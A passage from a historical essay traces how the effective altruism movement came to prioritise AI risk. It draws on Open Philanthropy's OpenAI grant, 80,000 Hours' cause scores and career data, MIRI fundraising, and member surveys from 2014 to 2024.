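Readers offered several defences in the comments. One, writing as Aceso Under Glass, thought Hoffman had ignored the possibility that the two organisations valued each other's help. She suggested that OpenAI might have wanted Karnofsky's advice and charged for the seat only to have an excuse for refusing other people, or that Open Philanthropy might have wanted to spend $30 million on AI and found nobody else able to use that much. She also asked what evidence there was that OpenAI, with famous founders and all the talent it wanted, needed anyone's endorsement.

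Hoffman answered that these stories contradicted Open Philanthropy's own explanation, which was based on the partnership. He said he would consider only the reasons it had given. That seems to me the right rule for judging a public charity, because people can always imagine a secret plan that makes a decision look wise. As for the blessing, he was thinking less of existing experts than of someone who, a year later, might want to help with AI safety, see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and assume this reflected a consensus.

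Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had been pledged a billion dollars but did not necessarily have the money, so $30 million might matter a good deal to it. Hoffman replied that this made things worse. He argued that either the grant was too small to matter and had bought approval, or it was big enough to expand an organisation that he thought was increasing the danger.

The sharpest defence came from a commenter who accepted most of Hoffman's account of the motives. The commenter guessed that Open Philanthropy thought Yudkowsky's abrasive manner drove capable researchers away from AI safety. On this view, large grants to more presentable groups would help the field by showing that it was not all like MIRI. This was speculation, though Open Philanthropy had complained about MIRI's manners. Aceso Under Glass added that it must hurt to have worried about AI before it was respectable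 and then watch the money go to latecomers, but that the latecomers might still be more effective.

According to later testimony in Musk's lawsuit, reported in California Insider's *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*, Musk had been paying OpenAI $5 million a quarter and stopped in 2017. He kept paying its office rent until 2020. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was half the $20 million a year OpenAI lost when he stopped. The comparison with a billion dollars was misleading, and the commenter who doubted the pledge was right. This weakens Hoffman's claim that the price was nominal and strengthens his other objection, that the grant helped OpenAI grow.

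### What the seat achieved

During 2017 the founders of OpenAI, which Karnofsky had joined, discussed creating a for-profit company to raise the money they needed to compete with Google. They considered giving Musk a majority interest and almost complete control, according to Bloomberg Government's report from the trial, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He would have appointed four of twelve directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would each have had one seat. Musk testified that his majority was meant to shrink quickly.

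The talks collapsed in September 2017, six months after the grant. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* blames Musk's demand for absolute control. It quotes notes from the time in which Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose. OpenAI published these notes to defend itself against Musk, so its account of who behaved badly deserves some suspicion. But both sides agree that the founders were seriously considering a for-profit company in the grant's first year.

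Musk left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money but limited their returns. The non-profit's board would control the company, which made a board seat more valuable, at least formally, because the company could raise billions. The new structure also made it harder for directors to act against the wishes of investors and staff.

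Open Philanthropy had planned to judge the partnership by whether it produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Outsiders can't easily tell whether it did, because boards meet in private and a director who persuades colleagues to take safety more seriously leaves little trace. The grant didn't bring Karnofsky's advisers, Amodei and Christiano, to OpenAI, since both were already there when Open Philanthropy made it.

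In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky ranked the OpenAI grant among neither Open Philanthropy's best nor its worst. He agreed that faster progress in AI left less time to prepare, other things being equal, but thought it highly debatable whether OpenAI had done harm overall. He guessed that OpenAI cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also stressed that much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions rather than to make it bigger.

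Other defenders have argued that OpenAI would certainly have existed without the grant and would only have had to look for new investors sooner. If so, the money did little to speed up AI, and the case for the grant depends almost entirely on what the board seat achieved.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after Dario and Daniela Amodei co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. He was married to Daniela by then, which gave him a clear conflict of interest. Helen Toner joined the board that September. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, where she investigated the grant to UCLA's law school (Open Philanthropy, *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*).

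In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and Toner lost her board seat. The dismissal was the clearest test of the kind of influence Open Philanthropy had wanted in 2017, though it would be unfair to attribute it to Open Philanthropy, since Toner had acted independently as a director. The directors had the legal power to remove the head of the company, but they could not keep him out once the staff and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, took his side.

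## Career advice, books and small donors within the movement

Open Philanthropy could fund research on AI safety, but few researchers were available to do it. In 2017 Wiblin, by then research director of 80,000 Hours, estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working directly on the problem. His organisation tried to find more, and by 2016 it ranked AI first among the world's problems. CEA's books for newcomers gave AI much less space, and in 2015 they were still mostly about poverty.

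### From an "unusual view" to first place

In January 2014, 80,000 Hours scored eleven causes from 1 to 5 on importance, tractability and "uncrowdedness", its word at the time for neglectedness. These are five of them:

| Cause | Importance | Tractability | Uncrowdedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritisation research | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Promoting effective altruism | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Global catastrophic risks | 4 | 2 | 5 |
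| Ending factory farming | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Global health | 2 | 5 | 3 |

80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* (2014) listed AI under global catastrophic risks, with asteroids, pandemics and nuclear weapons, rather than as a separate cause. The staff called it "an unusual view we take seriously" that some of the biggest risks would come from new technologies such as synthetic biology or artificial general intelligence. They gave catastrophic risks a low score for tractability because nobody knew what would reduce them, and because research might help someone discover a new danger. They gave the top two places to work that 80,000 Hours and CEA did themselves, and admitted they might be biased.

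The staff also worked out how the list would change for readers who disagreed with them. Catastrophic risks dropped out of the top five for readers who wanted to take fewer risks in doing good, trusted common sense more than the staff did, or cared less about future generations. AI's later rise therefore depended on readers sharing several of the staff's assumptions.

80,000 Hours' *The four big challenges*, an undated page from about 2015, still put extreme poverty first, factory farming second and catastrophic risks third. But the staff now singled out AI as especially dangerous and neglected, and they named Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates as supporters.

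In the same year they decided that the movement badly needed technical researchers in AI safety and published a guide to that career. A full profile of the problem followed in April 2016, announced in 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016). It put total funding for research on the risks from superintelligent machines at well under $10 million a year.

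### What the scores meant

80,000 Hours then worked with the Global Priorities Project, a CEA project that compared causes and advised governments, on a way to score problems numerically. The method estimates the good an extra dollar does by multiplying three ratios:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

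The first ratio is scale, the second is solvability and the third is neglectedness, and the percentages cancel out when the ratios are multiplied. 80,000 Hours had earlier judged solvability by impression, but now defined it as the share of a problem that doubling its resources would solve. The scores are logarithmic, so readers can add them instead of multiplying, and a two-point difference means a factor of ten. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, AI ranked first of ten areas in 2016 and health in developing countries ranked last. The gap in their scores implied that AI was more than a thousand times as promising.

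Wiblin published these scores for AI in 2017:

| Test | Score | Estimate behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 out of 16 | A 1 to 10 percent chance that AI causes a serious catastrophe within 100 years |
| Neglectedness | 8 out of 12 | About $10 million a year in funding |
| Solvability | 4 out of 8 | Doubling the effort would reduce the risk by about 1 percent |

The last estimate is a reduction of 1 percent of the existing risk, so a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would fall to 9.9 percent. Doubling the effort would therefore lower the chance of catastrophe by between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

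Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 7.4 billion people alive in 2016, and funders had to pay the extra $10 million every year for a century. They would spend $1 billion and save between 740,000 and 7.4 million lives in expectation, at $135 to $1,350 each. That is cheaper than GiveWell's figure of roughly $3,400 for mosquito nets, even without counting future generations. But if doubling the effort removed only a hundredth of a percent of the risk, the cost would be $13,500 to $135,000 a life, well above the figure for nets.

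Nobody had evidence that could distinguish 1 percent from 0.01 percent. A score of "4 out of 8" looks more like a measurement than it was, but the scoring system at least made 80,000 Hours state its guess, which readers could replace with their own.

Some people who took AI very seriously ranked it lower. Anders Sandberg of FHI responded to the list in a blog post, *Best problems to work on?*, which ranked nuclear war first, biotechnology second and AI third among existential risks for humanity as a whole. He thought AI might still come first for a group like FHI, which could help make up for its neglect. Career advisers likewise have to ask which problem a particular person should work on, and for a mathematician, say, that may not be the world's most serious one.

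### Who changed careers

Benjamin Todd, the head of 80,000 Hours, spent much of 2016 rewriting its general career guide. Readers opened the first article more than 155,000 times and the least popular 10,400 times. The guide to AI safety research had just over 8,000 views, according to the annual review by 80,000 Hours (2016). Most readers came for career help and may never have reached the part about AI.

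The small audience for AI was unusually useful, though. Through a form on its website, 80,000 Hours found 46 people who had studied a relevant technical subject, worried about existential risk, wanted to do safety research and had changed their plans because of the organization. It found them a mentor, David Krueger, the student who later ran safety meetings in Montreal. By the end of 2016, one of the 46 had a job at a leading AI company and another had joined CSER in Cambridge.

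80,000 Hours rated each change of career plan it recorded at 0.1, 1 or 10, depending on how much extra good it expected the change to do. Of the 32 changes it rated 10 in 2015 and 2016, four concerned AI: two people went into safety research, one into building up the field and one into graduate study in machine learning. Sixteen of the 32 changes were to jobs at effective altruist organisations.

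In a late 2016 survey, 415 people who had changed their plans said which problems they meant to work on. They could choose several.

| Problem | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Economic empowerment in poor countries | 37% |
| Health in poor countries | 36% |
| Climate change | 32% |
| Risks from AI | 26% |
| Factory farming | 19% |

Even among people who credited 80,000 Hours with changing their careers, more planned to work on health in poor countries than on AI, which the organization had rated over a thousand times more promising. In 80,000 Hours' *End of year update on plan changes* (2016), the staff estimated that only about 15 percent were switching into the areas the staff considered most important.

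The individual stories in 80,000 Hours' review are better evidence of how people came to focus on AI. Ben Garfinkel was about to graduate from Yale and was sceptical of AI risk when he met Wiblin at an event there. Wiblin talked to him over dinner and recommended *Superintelligence*. Garfinkel read it, took an internship at the Global Priorities Project, moved in with Wiblin and went on to work with Allan Dafoe on the global politics of AI. Nick Robinson started as a philosophy student and an intern at Giving What We Can, where people he met persuaded him to switch from international development to the long-run future. He became a data scientist who hoped to train safety researchers. Chris Cundy gave up his plan for a physics doctorate and took up machine learning. It helped that the workshops presented catastrophic risk as a reasonable thing to work on, because he had often heard the ideas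 put in a needlessly contrarian way.

These were some of the organisation's best cases, so they don't show how often its advice worked. Books and websites mattered in these cases, but much of the persuasion was personal and came through dinners, housemates and student groups.

In 2017, 80,000 Hours stopped giving workshops and put two full-time staff on individual coaching. Its AI profile drew about 3,000 readers a month and ended with an offer of help, which brought in one or two very promising people each month. Technical AI safety became the organisation's largest focus. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) reports that career plan changes rated 10 rose from 19 to 50 in a year, and that more than 15 people were at graduate school aiming to do technical safety research because of the organisation's advice. One had published a paper and three more were writing one.

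Fifteen students were a big addition to a field of fewer than 100 people, provided they stayed in it. The count is open to doubt because 80,000 Hours relied on people's own reports of what had influenced them, and its staff decided how much each change was worth. Many of the students already knew about effective altruism and might have gone into AI safety anyway, perhaps a couple of years later. The organisation conceded that it might mostly speed up career changes of this kind.

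Open Philanthropy supplied half of the $2.1 million that 80,000 Hours raised for its expansion in 2017. It was funding both new research posts and the advisers who steered students towards them. That is a sensible way to build a field, but it means the students' growing interest was not independent evidence that Open Philanthropy's judgement was right.

Todd now counts the early advice on AI among 80,000 Hours' successes, and points out in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that the organisation recommended work on AI risk long before ChatGPT. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* still puts risks from advanced AI first, and estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control.

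### Three pages in the Handbook

CEA published Carey's *The Effective Altruism Handbook* in April 2015 as a collection of short essays for newcomers. Peter Singer and William MacAskill wrote the introduction. Their examples of the world's problems were extreme poverty, ill health, climate change, gender inequality, animal suffering and war. They told readers that the easiest way to start was a regular donation to one of GiveWell's top charities.

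Nick Beckstead, Singer and Matt Wage contributed seven pages on preventing human extinction. They thought extinction would be terrible mainly because no future generations would exist. The threats they listed were asteroids, engineered diseases, nuclear war, extreme climate change and "dangerous future technologies". They didn't name AI, and they left open whether the best way to prevent extinction might be to improve the lives of people already alive.

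Three of the book's 135 pages were solely about AI, in a chapter on MIRI by its director, Luke Muehlhauser. He argued that research on Friendly AI was tractable, urgent and uncrowded, with perhaps fewer than five people in the world doing it full-time. He also wrote that failing to solve the problem would "render humanity's other efforts moot". A reader who believed this had little reason to care about the chapters on bed nets, but CEA put Muehlhauser's chapter near the back, between those on Charity Science and Animal Charity Evaluators.

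Several other contributors came from the circle that worried about AI. Yudkowsky wrote about scope neglect, the tendency to care hardly more about many victims than about a few. Carl Shulman wrote about careers in science, and Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts, wrote about the need for rough estimates. They were teaching newcomers to accept uncomfortable conclusions when the numbers supported them, a habit that Bostrom's argument requires.

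### *Doing Good Better* and its critics

MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* came out that summer, and its British publisher had pledged $60,000 for advertising. The book has no chapter on AI. Most of it concerns health charities, ethical shopping and careers, and the chapter on choosing a cause treats global catastrophic risks as one option alongside factory farming, migration and criminal justice. While MacAskill was introducing the public to this version of effective altruism, the careers charity he had helped to found was looking for AI safety researchers, a difference that critics later emphasized.

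The philosopher Amia Srinivasan reviewed the book in the London Review of Books in September 2015. Her review was titled "Stop the Robot Apocalypse", but her main complaint was political. She thought MacAskill asked what a well-off individual should do with spare money and ignored the institutions that made other people poor. His method compares the likely results of one more donation or one more worker, and she doubted anyone could use it to judge an attempt to replace capitalism. She concluded that the movement left the world much as it was, and that comfortable people might find this appealing.

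Wiblin had answered a similar charge that July. He argued that effective altruists were keen on political change where they thought it would work, and cited their interest in migration and criminal justice. Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher at Oxford, replied to Srinivasan and other critics in 2016. He argued that an individual can decide only how to use their own time and money, so must ask what those can achieve, whatever governments ought to be doing.

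McMahan was right about individuals, but a person can also spend time and money on politics. The movement's interest in AI made that part of Srinivasan's objection harder to dismiss. An organisation willing to guess how much doubling a budget would reduce the danger from superintelligence couldn't reasonably refuse to consider a political movement because its chances were too hard to estimate, though it could still judge those chances to be poor.

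*Doing Good Better* brought few recruits to 80,000 Hours, despite the book's prominence. Of 130 people who had changed their plans and said how they first heard of the organisation, 2 percent named the book and 18 percent named a friend.

### The Forum, policy papers and a different fear

Ryan Carey had also launched the EA Forum in September 2014, giving effective altruists a public site separate from LessWrong where they could publish and argue. AI charities could make their case there to people who also gave to GiveWell's charities, and readers could reply.

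The Global Priorities Project, which CEA ran with FHI, wrote for governments. Toby Ord, MacAskill, Beckstead and Bostrom helped write its 2014 policy brief on unprecedented technological risks, which covered AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and new methods of manufacturing. MIRI cited Ord's work on both poverty and existential risk as a sign that dividing the movement into separate causes was artificial.

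80,000 Hours claimed that the project had some influence outside AI. It cited Britain's decision in December 2015 to move £2.5 billion of aid spending in the direction the project had recommended, though the staff didn't know how far the project was responsible.

A smaller group feared AI for a different reason, that it might cause suffering on a huge scale. German-speaking effective altruists and the American writer Brian Tomasik had started the Foundational Research Institute in 2013 to study how to prevent such suffering. They thought some outcomes would be far worse than extinction. A badly designed AI might create enormous numbers of minds that could suffer, or fight other AIs in ways that caused suffering. Lukas Gloor, one of the institute's researchers, argued in 2016 for work on fail-safe measures that would keep an AI from causing a great deal of suffering even if it failed to do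 what people wanted.

In 2014, 80,000 Hours expected people who were pessimistic about the future to care less about some catastrophic risks, and it left those risks out of the top five on its suggested list for them. The institute's members were pessimists of roughly this kind, but they still concluded that AI was worth working on. There were reasons to work on AI besides preventing extinction, though the pessimists and the people focused on extinction would not always have wanted the same research.

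The Centre for Effective Altruism reported in *CEA update, December 2017* (2017) that it had incubated the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The institute's *GPI Research Agenda December 2017* (2017) described the movement's priorities quite differently from the Handbook. It listed the most common ones as global health and development, farm animal welfare, and existential risk "with a particular focus on AI".

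### MIRI and the small donors

Wiblin told readers that AI safety had more money than researchers to spend it on. He made an exception for unconventional groups, such as MIRI, that couldn't get academic grants.

Muehlhauser left MIRI for Open Philanthropy in June 2015, and Nate Soares took over as director. That August MIRI told effective altruists that "just in case" was not a good reason to donate. It thought a disaster was likely if AI research continued on its present course, and it expected people who strongly disagreed to work on something else. MIRI compared a donation to a monthly payment into a child's college fund, which is worthwhile even though no single payment decides the child's future.

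On the panel with Musk, Bostrom had said that people had a "low" probability of making a difference to AI risk, and some listeners thought he meant that the risk itself was far-fetched. He later explained to MIRI that he had meant the chance that any one person in the audience would save the world.

MIRI's two fundraisers in 2015 raised $960,000. Other donations added $467,000 and grants added $167,000, so donations made up about nine-tenths of its income that year.

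Soares made his case on the EA Forum in 2016, soon after Open Philanthropy had published its harsh review of MIRI's research, and he acknowledged the disagreement. He thought current machine learning methods were unlikely to produce systems that anyone could align, so researchers needed a better theory of how a machine reasons before someone built a very capable one. MIRI also chose problems that universities and companies were unlikely to take up. He asked for at least $750,000. By the end of October, MIRI had raised $589,248 from 251 donors, an average of about $2,350 each, and it raised the rest by late December.

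One commenter wasn't persuaded. It worried him that Open Philanthropy had put so much effort into assessing MIRI's work and still doubted its quality, and he didn't think MIRI's assurances could justify a budget of about $2 million a year. He bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds, payable to a charity of the winner's choice, on whether Open Philanthropy's next review would be more favourable. Shulman won, though the bet tested only Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI, which is easier to determine than whether MIRI was making AI safer.

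Donors had no good way to judge AI charities for themselves. A guide on the Forum, *2017 AI risk literature review and charity*, noted that nobody could measure how much a charity changed the risk, so AI had no equivalent of the years of life that GiveWell uses to compare health programmes. The guide reviewed a large number of the year's research papers and judged the charities by those instead, work that few people with a few thousand dollars to give would do.

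Most small donors preferred to trust an expert, and the available experts were often the same people. Beckstead and Daniel Dewey, who had both taken part in Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI, published evaluations that winter which MIRI cited as endorsements. In February 2017 CEA launched EA Funds, which let donors have a specialist choose charities for them. Its four funds covered global health, animal welfare, the effective altruism community and the long-term future, and Beckstead managed the last two.

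Wiblin made the Long-Term Future Fund his first suggestion for people who wanted to donate to AI safety, and disclosed that CEA, which ran it, was also the parent organization of 80,000 Hours. Beckstead, who made the fund's grants, still worked at Open Philanthropy, so members who wanted to support work that Open Philanthropy had overlooked were sending their donations to one of its own staff. He could already recommend much larger grants there to any group he thought deserved one, and he gave away very little of the fund's money in its first year.

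## What members thought: the surveys of 2014, 2015 and 2017

Few members of the movement could donate enough to make a difference to MIRI or had the training to do safety research, so donations and career changes are weak evidence of what most members believed. Volunteers surveyed members about their views in 2014, 2015 and 2017. Poverty was the most popular single cause in every survey, but opposition to AI risk as a cause shrank and support for it grew. The best evidence of that growth comes from 184 people who took both the 2015 and 2017 surveys.

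The surveys used convenience sampling, meaning that the organisers shared a link wherever they expected to find members and counted whoever answered. They couldn't draw a random sample because nobody had a list of effective altruists. How well the results describe the movement therefore depends on where they shared the link.

### The 2014 survey

Two groups, .impact and Charity Science, launched the first survey in May 2014. Hurford, Reese and colleagues report in *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* that 2,408 visitors opened the page. Of these, 1,146 answered a question about whether the label "effective altruist" fitted them, "however loosely", and 813 said yes. The results cover only those 813, about a dozen of whom had never heard the term before.

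The form listed ten causes, and members could tick as many as they supported.

| Cause | Members who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Poverty | 579 |
| Metacharity (expanding and improving the movement) | 422 |
| Rationality | 411 |
| Research on which causes to prioritise | 345 |
| Existential risk from AI | 332 |
| Environmentalism | 317 |
| Other existential risks | 301 |
| Animals | 296 |
| Politics | 291 |
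| Other far-future concerns | 233 |

Poverty had the support of 71 percent of members and AI had 41 percent. Another 109 members ticked at least one of the other two far-future options but not AI, so 441 people, or 54 percent, supported at least one far-future cause. The ranking depends on how causes are grouped, since metacharity, rationality and prioritisation together had 616 supporters, more than poverty. The figure for rationality is misleading because the option on the form was "improving rationality or science", and the report dropped "or science" from the name.

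The tick box didn't record how strongly members felt. Someone who thought AI was billions of times more important than mosquito nets would have ticked it, and so would someone who thought AI deserved a little money. The figure of 332 is therefore not a count of people who put AI first, and it isn't directly comparable with the numbers of AI supporters in later surveys.

In 2013, 77 of the members gave to MIRI, which ranked fourth behind the Against Malaria Foundation (211), the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worms (114), and GiveDirectly (101). But MIRI's donors were more likely to take part, because the survey link went out on MIRI's mailing list, while the organisers failed to get GiveWell or CEA to share it. The counts also contradict one another. The report lists only 213 people who gave to any charity. If 211 of them gave to the malaria charity and 114 to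 the worm charity, at least 112 must have given to both, yet the report lists only 95 who gave to more than one charity.

### How much LessWrong distorted the results

The team could trace how some members had reached the survey, and about half of those had come through LessWrong. Gregory Lewis, who had commented on the report before publication, thought this made the data nearly useless. In the forum discussion of *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, he argued that the results on AI would be skewed towards whatever LessWrong's readers cared about, and that nobody could tell by how much. He said he would not be very surprised if the survey over-represented those readers by a factor of three.

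The report gives enough detail to test this. Support for existential risk as a cause was 45.5 percent among people who came through LessWrong, 40.0 percent among those from the main effective altruism group on Facebook, and 33.9 percent among those the organisers had contacted personally, or 41.5 percent for the three groups combined. Giving each person from LessWrong a third of the weight, to correct for the error Lewis feared, lowers the combined figure to 39.4 percent. Lewis was right about the method, but this fault seems to have moved the result by only about two points. The correction is rough, since fewer than half of the people who used the LessWrong link said they had found the survey there.

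The people who never saw the survey link are a bigger worry. Giving What We Can had 644 members in November 2014, but Hurford and colleagues found only 72 people in their sample who had given 10 percent or more. Some of the missing members were students who had pledged less, but the survey probably missed many others, who had joined an organisation whose purpose was to fight poverty.

The team also messaged 200 randomly chosen members of the Facebook group and offered them a chance to win $250. Only 28 replied. Of these, 39.3 percent supported existential risk as a cause, almost the same share as among the Facebook members who had volunteered. That is mildly reassuring, but a sample of 28 is too small to rule out a large difference, and the 172 who did not reply may have had other opinions.

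### The 2015 survey

The next survey opened in November 2015, three months after Matthews's article. According to .impact's *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, 2,904 people took it and 2,352 of them considered themselves effective altruists, nearly three times as many as the year before. The organisers first released the survey only in the Facebook group and asked members not to share it, which gave them a group of known origin to compare with later respondents.

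They also replaced the tick boxes with a scale. Members rated each cause from "should get no resources", through "near-top", to the top priority. The team used much the same scale in 2017. Elsey and Moss note in *EA Survey* that some wording in those two years differed slightly from the later version but had the same meaning.

Poverty was the top priority for 37 percent of members. Research on which causes to prioritise came second with 9.4 percent, so AI can't have had more than that. About 16 percent thought the movement should devote nothing to AI. They probably outnumbered the members who put AI first, at a time when effective altruists were arguing over whether AI had taken over their movement.

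### The 2017 survey

Rethink Charity, the new name of .impact, ran the third survey from 19 April to 16 June 2017. McGeoch and Hurford (2017), in *EA Survey 2017 Series*, report that the team searched much more widely for members, approaching more than 300 groups and individuals. LessWrong's share of recruits had fallen to 2.2 percent, or 19 of the 856 people whose route to the survey the team could trace. Many others came from Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, and one commenter suspected that its readers were over-represented. McGeoch and Hurford warned that people from different sites favoured different causes, so an uneven mix could still distort the results.

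| Cause | Share naming it the top priority |
|---|---|
| Poverty | about 41% (601 people) |
| Research on which causes to prioritise | about 19% |
| AI | about 16% (237 people) |
| Far future, apart from AI | about 10% (150 people) |

The share of members who wanted no resources to go to AI fell from about 16 percent in 2015 to about 6 percent in 2017. The survey team described this as a fall since 2014 and 2015, but the 2014 form didn't offer that option, so only the comparison with 2015 is valid. Most of the outright opposition had gone within eighteen months, although five in six members still put another cause first.

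The rise in support for AI as a top priority, from at most 9.4 percent in 2015 to 16 percent in 2017, is harder to measure. The 2015 percentages seem to be shares of the whole sample, including members who skipped the question, while the 2017 percentages seem to exclude them. That difference alone would make every cause look more popular in 2017.

As people in the movement had long believed, the San Francisco Bay Area was unusual. There, 62.7 percent of members rated AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 44.6 percent elsewhere. Matthews had met his AI enthusiasts in the Bay Area, on Google's campus in Mountain View. But by 2017 the region was home to less than a tenth of the members who put AI first, because only 3.7 percent of those surveyed lived there.

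He had also described the movement as very male, and another part of the *EA Survey 2017 Series* counted 757 men among the 1,080 people who answered a question about gender. Among donors, 10.9 percent of the men had given to far-future organisations, compared with 1.6 percent of the women. A movement with equal numbers of men and women might have given less support to AI, though this difference doesn't show that sex is the cause. Far-future organisations received less money in total than any other group of charities. The survey form named only two of them, which may partly explain the low total.

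### The people who answered twice

Comparing yearly totals can mislead even if every sample is perfect. Suppose 20 of a movement's 100 members favour AI, and 30 of the others leave. AI's share rises from 20 percent to 29 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. An influx of new members could have a similar effect, and by 2015 new members were arriving faster than ever.

Hurford and Barnett (2017) got round this by comparing people with their own earlier answers. They matched 184 people who had taken both the 2015 and 2017 surveys, using encoded email addresses to keep the answers anonymous. They then counted how many had moved a cause into the top or near-top group and how many had moved it out. They published percentages, which convert into these numbers of people:

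| Rating | Moved in | Moved out | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as top or near-top | 36 (19.57%) | 7 (3.8%) | +29 |
| AI as top | 24 (13.04%) | 13 (7.07%) | +11 |
| Poverty as top or near-top | 9 (4.89%) | 17 (9.24%) | −8 |
| Poverty as top | 11 (5.98%) | 35 (19.02%) | −24 |

If members had been equally likely to move AI up or down, a split as uneven as 36 to 7 would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times, and one as uneven as 24 to 13 about once in ten. The panel is therefore strong evidence that these people came to take AI more seriously, but only weak evidence that more of them came to put it first. AI's net gain as a top priority was also less than half of poverty's net loss, so many of those who stopped putting poverty first must have chosen something else or given no cause the highest rating. Far-future causes other than AI gained a net 14 people in the top or near-top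 group, while politics lost 13.

The yearly totals did not show the movement away from poverty. The published share of members who put poverty first rose from 37 to 41 percent between the two surveys, but the share fell in the panel. Differences in how skipped questions were treated may explain some of this gap. New members probably explain more of it, by making up for the support lost among older members. In 2017, people who had learned of effective altruism in 2014 or later favored work on poverty much more than those who had learned of it earlier.

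In 2017, about half of longer-standing members rated AI a top or near-top priority, and a smaller share of newer members did. This fit what many effective altruists already believed, that people join out of concern about poverty and come to favor AI after a few years. But Hurford and Barnett found that in 2015 newcomers were less keen on poverty than longer-standing members were. Each year's recruits may have arrived with different opinions, in which case the newcomers of 2017 would not necessarily come to share the views of longer-standing members.

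The panel contains only 8 percent of the members who took the 2015 survey, and people willing to fill in a long form twice are probably more committed than most. It also leaves out anyone who quit the movement because they were tired of hearing about AI. The slight changes in wording could have affected the answers too, but a change to the scale should have pushed all causes the same way, and AI rose while poverty and politics fell. The panel doesn't show why members changed their views, so it can't settle whether they were following the movement's leaders.

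### One far-future cause or several

The survey team counted everything from mosquito nets to cash transfers as one cause, poverty, but split the far future into two options, AI and the rest. After publishing the 2017 results, the team tried to correct a graph and posted the wrong one by mistake. A reader pointed out that, on those figures, the two far-future options together would beat poverty. On the corrected figures, the two had at most 387 supporters combined, or 26 percent, well behind poverty's 601.

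Even that comparison depends on how to count the 19 percent who put prioritisation research first. This research helps people choose among causes, so someone might support it for the sake of the poor, animals or people not yet born, and the 2017 survey didn't record which of these mattered most to its supporters. The far future would have drawn level with poverty that year if a little over three-quarters of them cared most about future generations, and would have been ahead if nearly all of them did.

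In 2018 the form listed AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks separately. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* calls this "splitting the vote". When the researchers combined the four and counted each supporter once, poverty's lead shrank substantially but didn't disappear. Members of LessWrong, members of the EA Forum and people who had become involved through 80,000 Hours were more likely than others to put AI first.

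By 2022 a similar grouping gave the opposite result. Elsey and Moss found that 63.6 percent of members gave their highest rating, alone or in a tie, to a "longtermist" cause (the later term for far-future causes), and 46.8 percent gave it to a cause that helps people in the near term. But they counted five causes as longtermist and three as near-term, and a group with more causes has more chances to include someone's favourite.

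### Level with global health

In the 2024 survey, AI alone drew about as much support as global health and poverty, whereas earlier it had done so only when combined with other far-future causes. *EA Survey 2024*, by Pedersen and Moss, reports on about 1,850 responses. Around 70 percent of members rated AI a top or near-top priority, and a similar share did so for global health and poverty. AI was the top priority for 35 percent and global health for 30 percent, and their average ratings were about equal. Members who considered themselves highly engaged in the movement favoured AI more than the others did.

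Agreement that the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good had meanwhile fallen slightly since 2022. One reader asked why anyone still classed AI as a longtermist cause when many members expected the danger within ten years. The survey team answered that people who rated AI highly wanted to give almost twice as large a share of the movement's resources to longtermist causes. But the form defined longtermist causes to include global catastrophic risks, so someone afraid only for people already alive could have put AI there too. However, people who rated AI highly were also more likely to agree that the very long-term future matters most, so Bostrom's and Beckstead's kind of argument probably still had some influence.

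## Competing accounts of why the movement changed

The surveys show that members came to take AI more seriously, but not why. Members also disagree about when the movement changed. A table in Frank's *EA 1.0 and EA 2.0* (2022) puts the break in 2022, with mosquito nets before it and AI after it. *EA 1.0 vs. EA 2.0*, a forum post from June 2026, uses the same labels for a movement focused on poverty before 2013 and one focused on AI after 2017. Replying to Frank, a member since 2013 thought people exaggerated the change, since nearly all the global health organisations popular at that time still existed and most probably had more money. Another person answered that global health's share of the movement's funding had fallen from almost all in 2012 to 54 percent in 2022.

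People have offered five main explanations for the change: a plan that existed from the start, the influence of leaders, the evidence about AI, the kind of people who joined, and money. The dates matter in judging these explanations, because nothing that happened after the change can have caused it.

### An aim from the start

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, concludes in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023) that there were always two versions of effective altruism. In her account, newspapers and new recruits heard about ending global poverty, while committed members discussed existential risk, AI and other transhumanist interests. Phrases like "doing good" suited both versions, so nobody had to say which one they meant. Gleiberman spent four years reading the movement's websites and forums without taking part in them,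 and her study draws on 4,836 texts. She did no interviews because she expected members to be less candid with a researcher than with one another.

Her evidence about the people who built the movement goes back well before 2014:

| Year | Person | What Gleiberman found |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Toby Ord | Was already working with Bostrom, who had introduced him to existential risk when they met in Oxford in 2003 |
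| 2007 | Carl Shulman | Set out an agenda on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, that closely matches the movement's later one |
| 2009 | Rob Wiblin | Began blogging about Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's ideas |
| 2010 | Nick Beckstead | Co-founded Giving What We Can's first American chapter and wrote about existential risk, but spoke to the press about poverty |
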